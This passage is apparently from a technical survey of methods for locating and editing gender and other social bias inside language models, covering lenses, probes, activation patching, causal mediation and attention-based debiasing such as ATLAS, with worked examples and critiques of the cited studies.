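Here $u_{\text{she}}$ and $u_{\text{he}}$ are the two words' rows in $W_U$. The lens therefore measures how far the hidden state leans along one gender direction, which is taken from the output matrix and is the same at every layer. The ratio doesn't show how likely either word is, since probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.0004 and 0.0002. A profile should therefore also report the sum of the two probabilities.

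In *Layered Bias*, Prakash and Lee (2023) applied the lens to OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, three open decoders from Meta with 32 layers each. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated ending for sentences such as "The chess player was ___". The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotyped ending to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no overall preference. For gender, the three models scored 68 to 69 at the output.

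Scores generally rose with depth and peaked in the later layers. The rise was fairly steady on StereoSet but uneven on CrowS-Pairs, which compares pairs of nearly identical sentences. On religion, OPT-6.7B ranked anti-stereotyped endings above stereotyped ones in its early layers, but the order soon reversed. Prakash and Lee suggest that bias may originate in the middle layers, but they did not change any layer to test this.

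In *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, Xia (2025) used the lens to compare stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions. The gap between them peaked at layers 15 to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 12 to 15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, well before the end of either network. However, the prompts included a passage that encouraged the stereotype. On StereoSet, Llama chose the stereotyped answer in 61% of cases with this passage and 18% without it. The profile may therefore mostly show where the passage takes effect, and a stereotype in neutral text might appear at different layers.

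A preference in the middle of the network can also disappear before the output. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 50 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice a criminal or someone else. In two of the models, the lens showed a preference for sacrificing the criminal in the middle layers that reversed before the output. A gender preference could also disappear this way, though criminals are not a social group like women or Muslims.

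### Why early layers decode badly

Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's vectors, and earlier vectors may contain the same information in directions it wasn't fitted to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of layer 2, which may still be storing information about word position. Decoding such a layer often produces unrelated words or spreads the probability over many words. Prakash and Lee saw a milder form of this in a LLaMA model. After "day" in a sentence about Thanksgiving, some layers predicted "light" and "long", which often follow "day" but don't fit the sentence.

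A stereotype score from these layers can therefore be close to 50 because neither ending is a likely prediction. The lens may also show a late rise for preferences unrelated to stereotypes. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used the lens to trace a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. The preference was close to zero through the first half of every network, then appeared around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and in the last quarter of two Qwen models. A late rise in a bias profile may thus partly reflect the depth at which the output matrix can decode the vectors.

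The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the mismatch by training a separate linear map, plus a constant, for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. This usually makes early layers more readable, but, like a probe, the map may learn to predict the final output from cues that the model doesn't use in that way. Prakash and Lee left the tuned lens to future work.

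### Different profiles for the same model

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applied both methods to analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B. The probe typically found the correct answer in earlier layers than the lens did. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a similar gap for capital cities, which were present in the hidden states from the earliest layers but not in a direction that the output matrix decodes. Neither study was about bias, but a probe could likewise detect an association between "nurse" and "she" in earlier layers than the lens does.

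Probe profiles can also differ from profiles based on attention. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotyped answer, and the probes worked well even in layers with little biased attention.

The most direct evidence on stereotypes comes from Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*. They trained probes to tell stereotyped answers from correct ones in four languages and six social categories. They also used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if a layer's vectors came from a different version of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did best at layer 15 of 32, while the estimated influence on the output was greatest at the last layer. The gap between these two layers was 53% of the network's depth in Llama,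 and the corresponding gap was 48% in Gemma-2-9B and 36% in Qwen3-8B.

The size of this gap depends partly on the design. In the probe's training data, the stereotyped answer was always wrong, so the probe may have learned to recognise answers that contradict the text. And because the last layer feeds the output directly, this kind of estimate captures its influence more easily. Still, the best layer for reading a stereotype clearly differed from the layer with the most estimated influence.

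### What each profile justifies

| Profile | Reasonable next step | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gender is easiest to read in the last layer | Test systems that use last-layer vectors, such as a CV search tool | The last layer is stereotyped, or is where the signal originates |
| Gender is hard to read in the middle layers | Repeat the test with more texts and other token positions | The middle layers have removed gender |
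| A stereotype probe peaks in the middle, influence on the output at the end | Try interventions at several depths | The probe's best layer is the best place to edit |
| The lens shows a preference only in late layers | Train probes on the earlier layers | The earlier layers are unbiased |
| The lens shows a preference that later reverses | Check the model's actual answers | The model's output is biased |

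Xia's experiments show the risk of choosing an edit from a profile alone. Xia shifted Llama's hidden states at layer 16, where lens readings had located the bias, as a comparison for a new debiasing method. 97% of the outputs were invalid at all four strengths tested. Xia attributes this to conflict with the model's safety training, but the test covered only one layer and one way of editing, so a gentler edit or a different layer might work. Layer numbers also don't transfer between models. Xia's method looks for the peak only from layer 15 onwards, which would miss most of the range found in Qwen.

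Using a probe and the lens together can help rule out layers for steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much more often the correct word ranks first when a small trained network adjusts the hidden state before decoding. In layers where this increase is large, the hidden state contains the information but not in a form that the output matrix can decode, and steering is unlikely to work.

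Further training can change a profile too. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained their encoders to predict occupations, gender became much harder to read, especially in the last layers, and compression often fell below that of the random baseline. An engineer who fine-tunes a model should therefore measure it again before deciding where to intervene.

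## Testing whether a stage causes biased output

A probe or detector may find that a stage links "nurse" with "she" even though the rest of the model never uses the link. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* cites studies that found social bias inside models whose outputs were unbiased.

A large change in a key can leave an attention head's response unchanged, because the head responds to a key only through its dot product with a query. Suppose that replacing "nurse" with "engineer" changes a key by (0, 5), and that the query is (3, 0). The dot product stays the same, whereas a much smaller change of (1, 0) would raise it by 3. Similarly, a head that gives a word almost no attention passes on almost none of that word's value vector. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore measures separately how much a key or value changes and how strongly the head responds to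 the change.

The usual way to test whether the output depends on a stage is activation patching, which runs the model on two similar sentences and copies a vector from one run into the other.

### Causal mediation analysis

Vig and colleagues based their tests on causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. In their medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug has a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, an edit to the text takes the place of the drug, and any internal component can be the mediator.

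Their measure of bias is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun})}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun})}$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

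The direct and indirect effects come from runs that combine the two sentences. If $z$ is the component under study,

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

For the direct effect, the input is "The man said that", but $z$ keeps its value from "The nurse said that". For the indirect effect, the input is "The nurse said that", but $z$ takes its value from "The man said that". If changing $z$ this way doubles the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the component has an indirect effect of 1.

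Only part of the total effect of 92.6 comes from stereotype. If GPT-2 had given both pronouns the same probability after "nurse", the total effect would still be 12.1, because "man" rightly makes "he" more likely. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore encode the stated gender of "man" and have little to do with stereotypes about nurses. Replacing "nurse" with another occupation avoids this problem.

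### What Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2

The average total effect across 2,873 sentences like the one about the nurse was 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights. Vig and colleagues then replaced individual neurons, here meaning single numbers in the occupation word's vector. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embedding and the first layer. Replacing the top 4% of neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them.

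Changing neurons one at a time gave effects that added up to 4.0, compared with an effect of 112.3 when all neurons changed together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but part of the gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio. For example, if two components each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8. The logarithm of the ratio would show no amplification here, because each component adds the same amount to it whether changed alone or with the other.

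Vig and colleagues used a different task for attention heads. The prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" already includes the pronoun, and the model has to continue with either "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". They replaced one head's attention weights but left its values unchanged, so this experiment tests the combined result of queries and keys.

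A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the attention weights than around them. But the total effect in this task was small, at 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 0.07 in the random copy.

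The results for BERT were less clear. BERT fills in masked words and has no single natural way to score a two-word continuation, so Vig and colleagues tried six methods. In BERT-large, a few heads stood out under one method and none did under another. The total effect also varied with the method, from 0.30 to 0.95. These results neither confirm nor rule out that a small group of heads is responsible for the biased output in BERT.

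### Separating feed-forward networks from attention

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested feed-forward networks and attention separately in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" and ran each model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model read the sentence normally.
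2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of all the words. This reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by an average of 0.229 and 0.354 in the two models.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but returned one component to its clean value, then measured how much of the gap came back.

Restoring hidden states had the most effect at the occupation's last token in the lower layers and at the final word of the sentence in the upper layers. Feed-forward outputs had large effects at the occupation's last token in the lower layers, and attention outputs had large effects at the final word in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, some upper-layer feed-forward networks also contributed, including the one in layer 35.

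Restoring a hidden state also changes every later component that takes it as input, so this experiment alone doesn't show which component matters. Cai and colleagues therefore repeated it while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring hidden states in the lower layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in the upper layers kept most of its effect. They did the same with attention. They conclude from these comparisons that lower feed-forward networks add the gender association to the occupation's vector, and that attention in later layers brings it to the final word, where the model predicts the pronoun.

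The role of late attention is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because those layers are close to the output. The result for the lower feed-forward networks is more informative but also less certain, because noise in every word damages much more than the gender information. Suppose the model gives pronouns a total probability of 5%, with 4% for "she" and 1% for "he". If restoring a component raises the total to 50% with the same split, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.30. The component has helped the model predict a pronoun, but the ratio of "she" to "he" is still four to one.

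The design may also exaggerate the peaks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested similar methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. The peak in the feed-forward layers was two to five times higher when they added noise than when they replaced a word with a similar one. Restoring several neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Cai and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, so their results support a role for a broad region of the network rather than any single layer.

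### Different heads in the same model

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched for biased heads in GPT-2 small using mediation analysis, automated circuit discovery and DiffMask+. Automated circuit discovery removes connections between components and keeps those whose removal changes the bias. DiffMask+ trains a mask over the heads to change the predicted pronoun as much as possible while replacing few heads and changing little else in the output.

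Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle of the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the test sentences. Their 5,083 prompts, such as "The nurse said that", have the model choose a pronoun. Vig and colleagues' head results came from sentences in which the model has to identify whom a given pronoun refers to. Chintam and colleagues also used a different intervention, replacing each head's output, which depends on its values as well as its attention weights.

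Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. If these heads matter, this should reduce bias more than retraining ten random heads. On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the selected heads improved the score by 3.5% to 4.8%, while retraining the random heads slightly worsened it. On WinoBias, which pairs a pronoun with two occupations, retraining the selected heads improved the score by only 0.9% to 1.4%, less than the 1.9% from retraining the random heads. The heads that influence which pronoun the model chooses therefore seem to have little influence on how it interprets one, which supports the explanation based on the sentences.

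### No stable location in fine-tuned BERT

Leteno and colleagues found no layer responsible for gender bias in their occupation classifiers, either in BERT or in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers. They also silenced attention heads and measured the change in equalized odds, the gap between how often the model correctly recognises women and men in the same occupation. Heads differed most in their effect on rare occupations with very unequal numbers of men and women. Fine-tuning the model again changed which heads had the largest effects.

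This experiment could not have identified a single responsible head, because each test disabled the same-numbered head in every layer at once. Head 3 in layer 1 and head 3 in layer 12 share only a number, so disabling both, along with ten others, can't show which one matters. The change after repeated fine-tuning is stronger evidence, and it means that a map of biased heads may apply to only one trained copy of a model, even when another copy started from the same pre-trained weights and learned the same task.

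### Connections between components

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for the connections that carry bias in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama 2 about 1.6 million, so testing each one separately would take too long. They instead used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

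Their prompts concerned occupations ("The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded") and nationalities ("Afghan people are so"). For comparison, they replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the occupation with "broadcaster", for which the models' predictions were most gender-neutral. They report that a few layers contain most of the important edges. These were layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 small and mainly layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 in GPT-2 large. For Llama 2, however, they list 14 of the 32 layers. Reducing the bias measure by 90% required a large share of the edges, the top 40% in GPT-2 small and Llama 2 and the top 60% in GPT-2 large.

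The important edges were stable in some comparisons and not in others:

- For gender, many edges stayed the same when "did a mistake, and everyone scolded" became "did a miracle, and everyone praised".
- For nationality, hardly any stayed the same when "As expected" came before the sentence, although the meaning barely changed.
- Gender and nationality shared few or no edges.
- Fine-tuning changed the edges, even on Shakespeare's works, which have nothing to do with the test sentences.

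Chandna and colleagues also checked the estimates by replacing the values on the highest-scoring edges with those from the comparison sentences. For the two gender prompts, bias fell by 20% and 22% in GPT-2 small and by 25% and 29% in Llama 2, but by only 1% and 3% in GPT-2 large. A high estimated score doesn't guarantee a large effect, so the fast method's best candidates still need to be confirmed with real patches. The replacements also tended to make the models worse at judging grammar and recognising names, so the same edges contribute to other tasks.

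The edge scores in GPT-2 small bear on Li and colleagues' claim about queries and keys. The three highest-scoring edges for male-biased occupations all started at the embedding. One led to the first feed-forward network, and the other two led to the key and query inputs of a single head in the first layer. In GPT-2 large and Llama 2, the top edges mostly ran from late feed-forward networks or heads to the output. Queries and keys may therefore matter for gender bias in GPT-2 small, but the same pattern did not appear in the larger models.

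### Why the locations differ

| Study | Model | Task | What changed | Where the effect was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | GPT-2 | Choose a pronoun | Neurons at the occupation | Embedding and first layer |
| Vig and colleagues, heads | GPT-2 | Interpret a pronoun | Attention weights from the final word | Middle layers |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Choose a pronoun | Components restored after noise | Lower feed-forward networks, late attention |
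| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Choose a pronoun | Head outputs at the final word | Mostly the last four layers |
| Leteno and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT | Recognise an occupation | Heads silenced across all layers | No stable location |
| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 2 | Continue a sentence | Edges between components | Depends on model and wording |

Much of the disagreement about GPT-2 comes from testing different positions in the sentence. When the model chooses a pronoun after "The nurse said that", the association starts in the vector for "nurse" and has to reach the final word. Changing the vector for "nurse" therefore works best in early layers, before its content has spread to other words, while changing the vector at the final word works best in late layers, after the association has arrived. Cai and colleagues tested both positions and found both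 effects in the same models. The middle-layer heads don't contradict this, because they were found using sentences in which the model interprets a pronoun rather than choosing one.

It is unclear whether bias is more spread out in BERT than in decoders. No comparison has yet used the same task, intervention and output measure on both. The BERT results in the table come from classifiers with extra training, and Vig and colleagues' own BERT results depended on how they scored the continuations.

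The result can also depend on how the output is measured. *It's How You Ask* patched each of a model's 28 layers with vectors from differently worded prompts and used KL divergence to measure how much the whole distribution of next words changed. The effect was largest in layers 0 to 7, at about 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. But KL divergence counts a change in any word, so it would include a change of topic as well as a change from "she" to "he". The high values in the early layers show that wording has a strong effect there, but measuring the effect on bias requires a narrower measure.

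The choice of which word to replace can change which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda tested patching on the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", for which the main heads were already known. Three of these heads copy the name into the answer. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three, while changing the two names in the first clause found them all with almost every method. A bias study that uses only one kind of replacement can also miss important heads.

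### Patching each stage separately

A decoder test can use the pair "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that". Neither sentence states a gender, so the difference in pronouns comes from the occupations. Both occupations must consist of the same number of tokens, so that every vector has a counterpart at the same position. The output measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two pronouns:

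$$D = \log \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

Suppose $D$ is 2.0 for "nurse" and −1.0 for "engineer". If copying a vector from the engineer sentence into the nurse sentence lowers $D$ to 1.4, the change of 0.6 is 20% of the 3.0 difference between the two sentences.

Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of measure, as do Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It is unaffected by components that make both pronouns more likely by the same factor, so it would have avoided the problem in Cai and colleagues' measure. But a patch that damages the model can also push $D$ towards zero, so the two probabilities should appear beside $D$.

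The table shows what to copy at each stage. In these sentences the model predicts the pronoun at the word "that", so the queries and the averaged attention come from that word's position.

| Stage | Copy from the engineer sentence | Keep from the nurse sentence | What the patch isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The query of "that" in one head | All keys and values | The effect of the query on where the head attends |
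| Key | The key of the occupation | The query, the other keys and all values | How much attention the occupation receives |
| Value | The value of the occupation | All attention weights | What the head passes on from the occupation |
| Averaged attention | The head's output at "that", before the output projection | All other heads and the residual connection | The head's whole contribution at that position |
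| Feed-forward | The network's output at one word | The vector that bypasses the network | What the network adds at that word |

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives exact rules for the first three patches. It replaces the query after normalisation and rotary encoding, so the new query is in the form the head uses. For a key patch, it recalculates the attention scores of only one query head, so the patch affects just that head even in models whose query heads share keys. For a value patch, it keeps the original attention weights.

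These patches avoid a problem with Li and colleagues' detector, whose score can change when the queries are scaled up and the keys scaled down. A patched query is still multiplied by the model's own keys, so the scaling cancels as it does in normal use. In the first layer, the query of "that" depends only on the word and its position, so it is the same in both sentences. If patching it changes the output, the code contains an error.

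#### Effects that don't add up

The effects of separate patches need not add up to the effect of patching the whole head. Suppose a head gives "nurse" a weight of 0.5, the value of "nurse" would add 2 to $D$ at full weight, and the other words add nothing. The head then contributes 1.0 to $D$. In the other sentence, it gives "engineer" a weight of 0.2, and the value of "engineer" would add −1 at full weight.

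| Patch | Weight | Value | Contribution to $D$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | |
| Attention weights only | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Value only | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Averaged attention | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The value patch has a larger effect than the patch of the whole head, because the head attends less to "engineer" than to "nurse". The same thing happens between queries and keys. If $q$ and $k$ come from the nurse sentence and $q'$ and $k'$ from the engineer sentence, the full change in their dot product is

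$$q' \cdot k' - q \cdot k = \underbrace{(q' - q) \cdot k}_{\text{query patch}} + \underbrace{q \cdot (k' - k)}_{\text{key patch}} + \underbrace{(q' - q) \cdot (k' - k)}_{\text{both together}}$$

A study should therefore also patch queries and keys together, which amounts to replacing the attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did. If Li and colleagues are right that queries and keys introduce most of the bias, this joint patch should usually change $D$ more than the value patch does. They made that claim about BERT, so the test needs to run on BERT, with the model predicting a masked pronoun instead of the next word.

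#### Choosing positions and layers

Patching only the occupation's keys and values can miss part of the association. From the second layer on, the vector for "said" may also contain information about the nurse, and "that" can get it from there. The researcher can patch the occupation alone, then all earlier words together, and compare the results. This matters even more in BERT, because every word, even those before the occupation, can attend to it from the first layer on.

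Patching the averaged attention is a good first step because it needs only one test per head. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses a similar patch, replacing only one head's output at the final token. Heads with a clear effect can then be tested with the query, key and value patches. For feed-forward networks, Cai and colleagues' results suggest testing the occupation and the final word separately, one layer at a time. Testing windows of several layers makes sense only if single layers have very small effects.

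When a study tests hundreds of heads, some will seem important by chance. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests all 1,152 heads of its model on one set of examples, then patches the best ones simultaneously on another set. A bias study could likewise select heads using some occupations and patch them on the rest.

#### Direct and passed-on effects

Patching a feed-forward output in layer 3 also changes what every later layer receives. A large effect may therefore come from a later head that uses the association, rather than directly from the patched output. Path patching separates the two possibilities by returning the later components to their original values, so that only the chosen path carries the change. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which examines how Qwen3 models and GPT-2 choose between singular and plural pronouns, describes this procedure for units as small as the value vector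 of one token in one head.

#### Patching in both directions

Copying a component's activations from the engineer sentence into the nurse sentence tests whether the model needs that component to prefer "she". Copying them in the other direction tests whether the component is enough to produce that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same association and either is enough, removing the association from one head changes little, but adding it to either has a clear effect. If the model needs both heads, removing the association from one has a clear effect, but adding it to only one does nothing.

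Some models also have backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head whose removal lowers $D$ by 0.3 may have been contributing 1.0, so a small effect in one direction isn't enough to rule out a stage as a cause of biased output.

#### Stated gender

A component that passes the patching test may also carry gender information stated in the text. Testing the same patch on "The woman said that" shows whether the model still prefers "she". Heads that handle pronouns pose this risk. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) patched head outputs before the output projection to find heads that track which pronoun belongs to which occupation. Removing a small set of them caused large drops in accuracy when the model had to reuse a pronoun the text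 had given. If a head carries both the stereotype and the stated gender, switching it off would reduce the bias but introduce errors about real people.

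## Debiasing inside attention: weights, heads and projection matrices

Patching can show that an attention head carries a stereotype to the output. An engineer can then edit the head's queries and keys to change which words it attends to, or its values and output projection to change what it passes on from those words.

### What an edit at each site can change

In "The nurse said that", editing the query of "that" changes how the head distributes its attention at that word only. Editing the key of "nurse" changes how much attention every later word gives to "nurse", and in models that share keys across heads, it does so in several heads at once. After either edit, the head's output is still a weighted average of the same value vectors, so the content available to the head is unchanged.

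Editing the value vector of "nurse" changes what every word that attends to it receives, while editing the output projection affects everything the head passes on, whichever word it came from.

Suppose a head gives "nurse" a weight of 0.5, the other words contribute nothing, and the value vector of "nurse" is (2, 4). The first number is the lean towards "she" and the second represents the occupation.

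| Edit | Head's output at "that" |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) |
| Halve the attention weight | (0.5, 1) |
| Remove the first number from the value | (0, 2) |
| Switch off the head | (0, 0) |

Halving the attention weight removes half of the stereotype but also half of the information about the occupation. Editing the value vector removes only the stereotype, provided the engineer knows the stereotype's direction, but that direction may also carry gender that the text states explicitly. A permanent change to the value or output matrix applies to all words, so it could remove the gender of "woman" from "The woman said that".

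Changing attention weights makes the most sense when a head attends to two competing words, such as "he" and "she", because the edit can then shift the balance between them. None of these edits affects an association that the residual connection carries past the head.

### Scaling attention weights with ATLAS

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, introduce ATLAS, a method that edits attention weights while the model is running. It applies to questions that force a choice between two candidates. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so Adiga and colleagues count any preference as bias and measure it by the ratio

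$$b = \frac{p(\text{favoured candidate})}{p(\text{other candidate})}$$

which is 1 when there is no preference. ATLAS has four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt once. The program notes which candidate is more likely and how much attention the last token gives that candidate in each layer, averaged over the heads.
2. It ranks the layers by this attention and selects the top three.
3. In the highest-ranked layer, it multiplies the attention weights from the last token to the favoured candidate by a factor $\lambda$. It tries up to 11 values, from 1 down to 0.01, and stops when $b$ begins to rise.
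4. It keeps the best factor, ranks the remaining layers again, and repeats the search in two more layers.

Searching one layer at a time takes at most 33 trials per prompt, while testing every combination takes 1,331. For the Uber question in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the search selected 0.01 in layer 19 and then 0.6 in layer 21, where $b$ was very close to 1.

ATLAS scales the weights after the softmax and leaves the other weights alone, so they no longer add up to 1. If the favoured candidate $c$ is a single token and $T$ is the last token, each head's output in that layer becomes

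$$\tilde a_T = a_T - (1 - \lambda)\,\alpha_{Tc}\, v_c$$

Shrinking the candidate's value vector by the same factor, for the last token only, would have the same effect. Editing a query or key has a different effect because the edit comes before the softmax. Suppose "he" has a weight of 0.30 and "she" 0.11. Halving the weight of "he" after the softmax leaves 0.15 and 0.11. Lowering its score enough to halve its weight relative to the other words gives 0.18 and 0.13, because the softmax redistributes part of the lost weight.

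#### Results

The last token's attention to the candidates was concentrated in roughly the last third of the layers, around layer 20 in GPT-J. To summarise bias across prompts, Adiga and colleagues averaged $e^{1-b}$, which is 1 for no preference and 0.37 when one candidate is twice as likely as the other. They tested 11 categories of BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, and adapted versions of CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender. In the WinoGender prompts, the model must choose "he" or "she" to fill a gap in a sentence about people in different roles, such as a doctor and a patient.

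| Model | BBQ, gender identity | WinoGender | Average gain over 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.341 → 0.716 | 0.370 → 0.969 | 0.313 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.309 → 0.494 | 0.068 → 0.153 | 0.190 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.426 → 0.636 | 0.728 → 0.815 | 0.173 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.497 → 0.669 | 0.255 → 0.409 | 0.127 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 0.28, but the four models' gains average 0.20. Swapping the order of the candidates hardly changed GPT-J's scores. Telling GPT-J to act as a fair and impartial judge raised its gender identity score by only 0.044.

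The edit had little effect on fluency. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, rose by an average of 0.34% for GPT-J's answers. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) gave a figure of 0.82% in an earlier version of the paper with the same title.

The gains in the bias score are weaker evidence than they look, because ATLAS chooses $\lambda$ separately for each prompt to bring $b$ close to 1, and the score depends only on $b$. Since the search includes $\lambda = 1$, which changes nothing, the score can hardly get worse. A stricter test would choose the layers and factors on one set of prompts and measure bias on another.

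Adiga and colleagues also sampled GPT-J's answers to the age questions under 27 combinations of sampling settings and counted how often it chose each candidate. With ATLAS, the imbalance shrank in 15 combinations and grew in 6. This result is more modest than the rise in the age score from 0.309 to 0.746.

Equal probabilities also don't guarantee a correct answer. When GPT-J always gave its most likely answer, ATLAS changed the chosen candidate in 53.6% of the gender identity questions, so the model still named someone even though the text didn't identify the person. BBQ normally includes a "do not know" option, but Adiga and colleagues explain that a model generating free text has no such predefined choice. ATLAS doesn't check whether a preference is justified, so it would still push the two probabilities together if the text did identify the person.

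#### What the layer ranking finds

On BBQ, editing GPT-J's three highest-ranked layers, or just the highest-ranked one, reduced $b$ more than editing three random layers or three from the middle or bottom of the ranking. Adiga and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking locates bias. But by the formula above, the edit can change the output by at most $\alpha_{Tc} v_c$, so much of this difference would appear even if the ranking didn't locate bias. The edit can remove up to a fifth of the candidate's value vector from the output in a layer where the candidate has a weight of 0.2, but only a five-hundredth where the weight is 0.002.

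They also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two candidates, which would be a more natural measure of bias. This worked less well in all 11 categories. For gender identity, the score was 0.616, compared with 0.716 when they ranked by attention to the favoured candidate alone. A layer that attends strongly and equally to both candidates can therefore be a good place to edit.

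The ranking shows where the last token reads the favoured candidate, but the bias may arise elsewhere. An earlier feed-forward network may already have written a stereotype about phones into the vector for "grandfather". Cai and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with gender and occupations.

How ATLAS handles split words can also affect its ranking of layers. It ranks them using only attention to a word's first piece, such as "grand" in "grandfather", although it scales the weights of all pieces. A layer that attends mainly to "father" would therefore rank too low.

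### Scoring and masking whole heads

*Bias A-head?* selects heads by their effect on SEAT, a test of associations between groups of words. For each stereotyped word $w$, SEAT takes the average cosine similarity with female words minus the average with male words, $s(w)$. It then compares words with a female stereotype, $X$, and words with a male stereotype, $Y$:

$$\mathrm{SEAT} = \frac{\left|\,\mathrm{mean}_{X}\, s - \mathrm{mean}_{Y}\, s\,\right|}{\text{standard deviation of } s}$$

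To score a head, the method multiplies its output by a number $m_h$, normally 1, and calculates

$$r_h = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{SEAT}}{\partial m_h}$$

Turning the head down slightly would reduce the measured bias if $r_h$ is positive and increase it if $r_h$ is negative. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads. The derivative describes only a small change from full strength, so the effect of switching a head off completely needs a separate test.

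In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. The table shows the effect of masking different sets of heads (setting their outputs to zero). Pseudo-perplexity is the equivalent of perplexity for models that fill in masked words.

| Masked heads | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
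| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Masking three heads reduced SEAT by about 10% with little effect on language modelling. Masking the other 42 as well did not reduce it further and made the model much worse at predicting text. The comparison with random heads shows that the scores contain useful information, but most of the measured bias remained.

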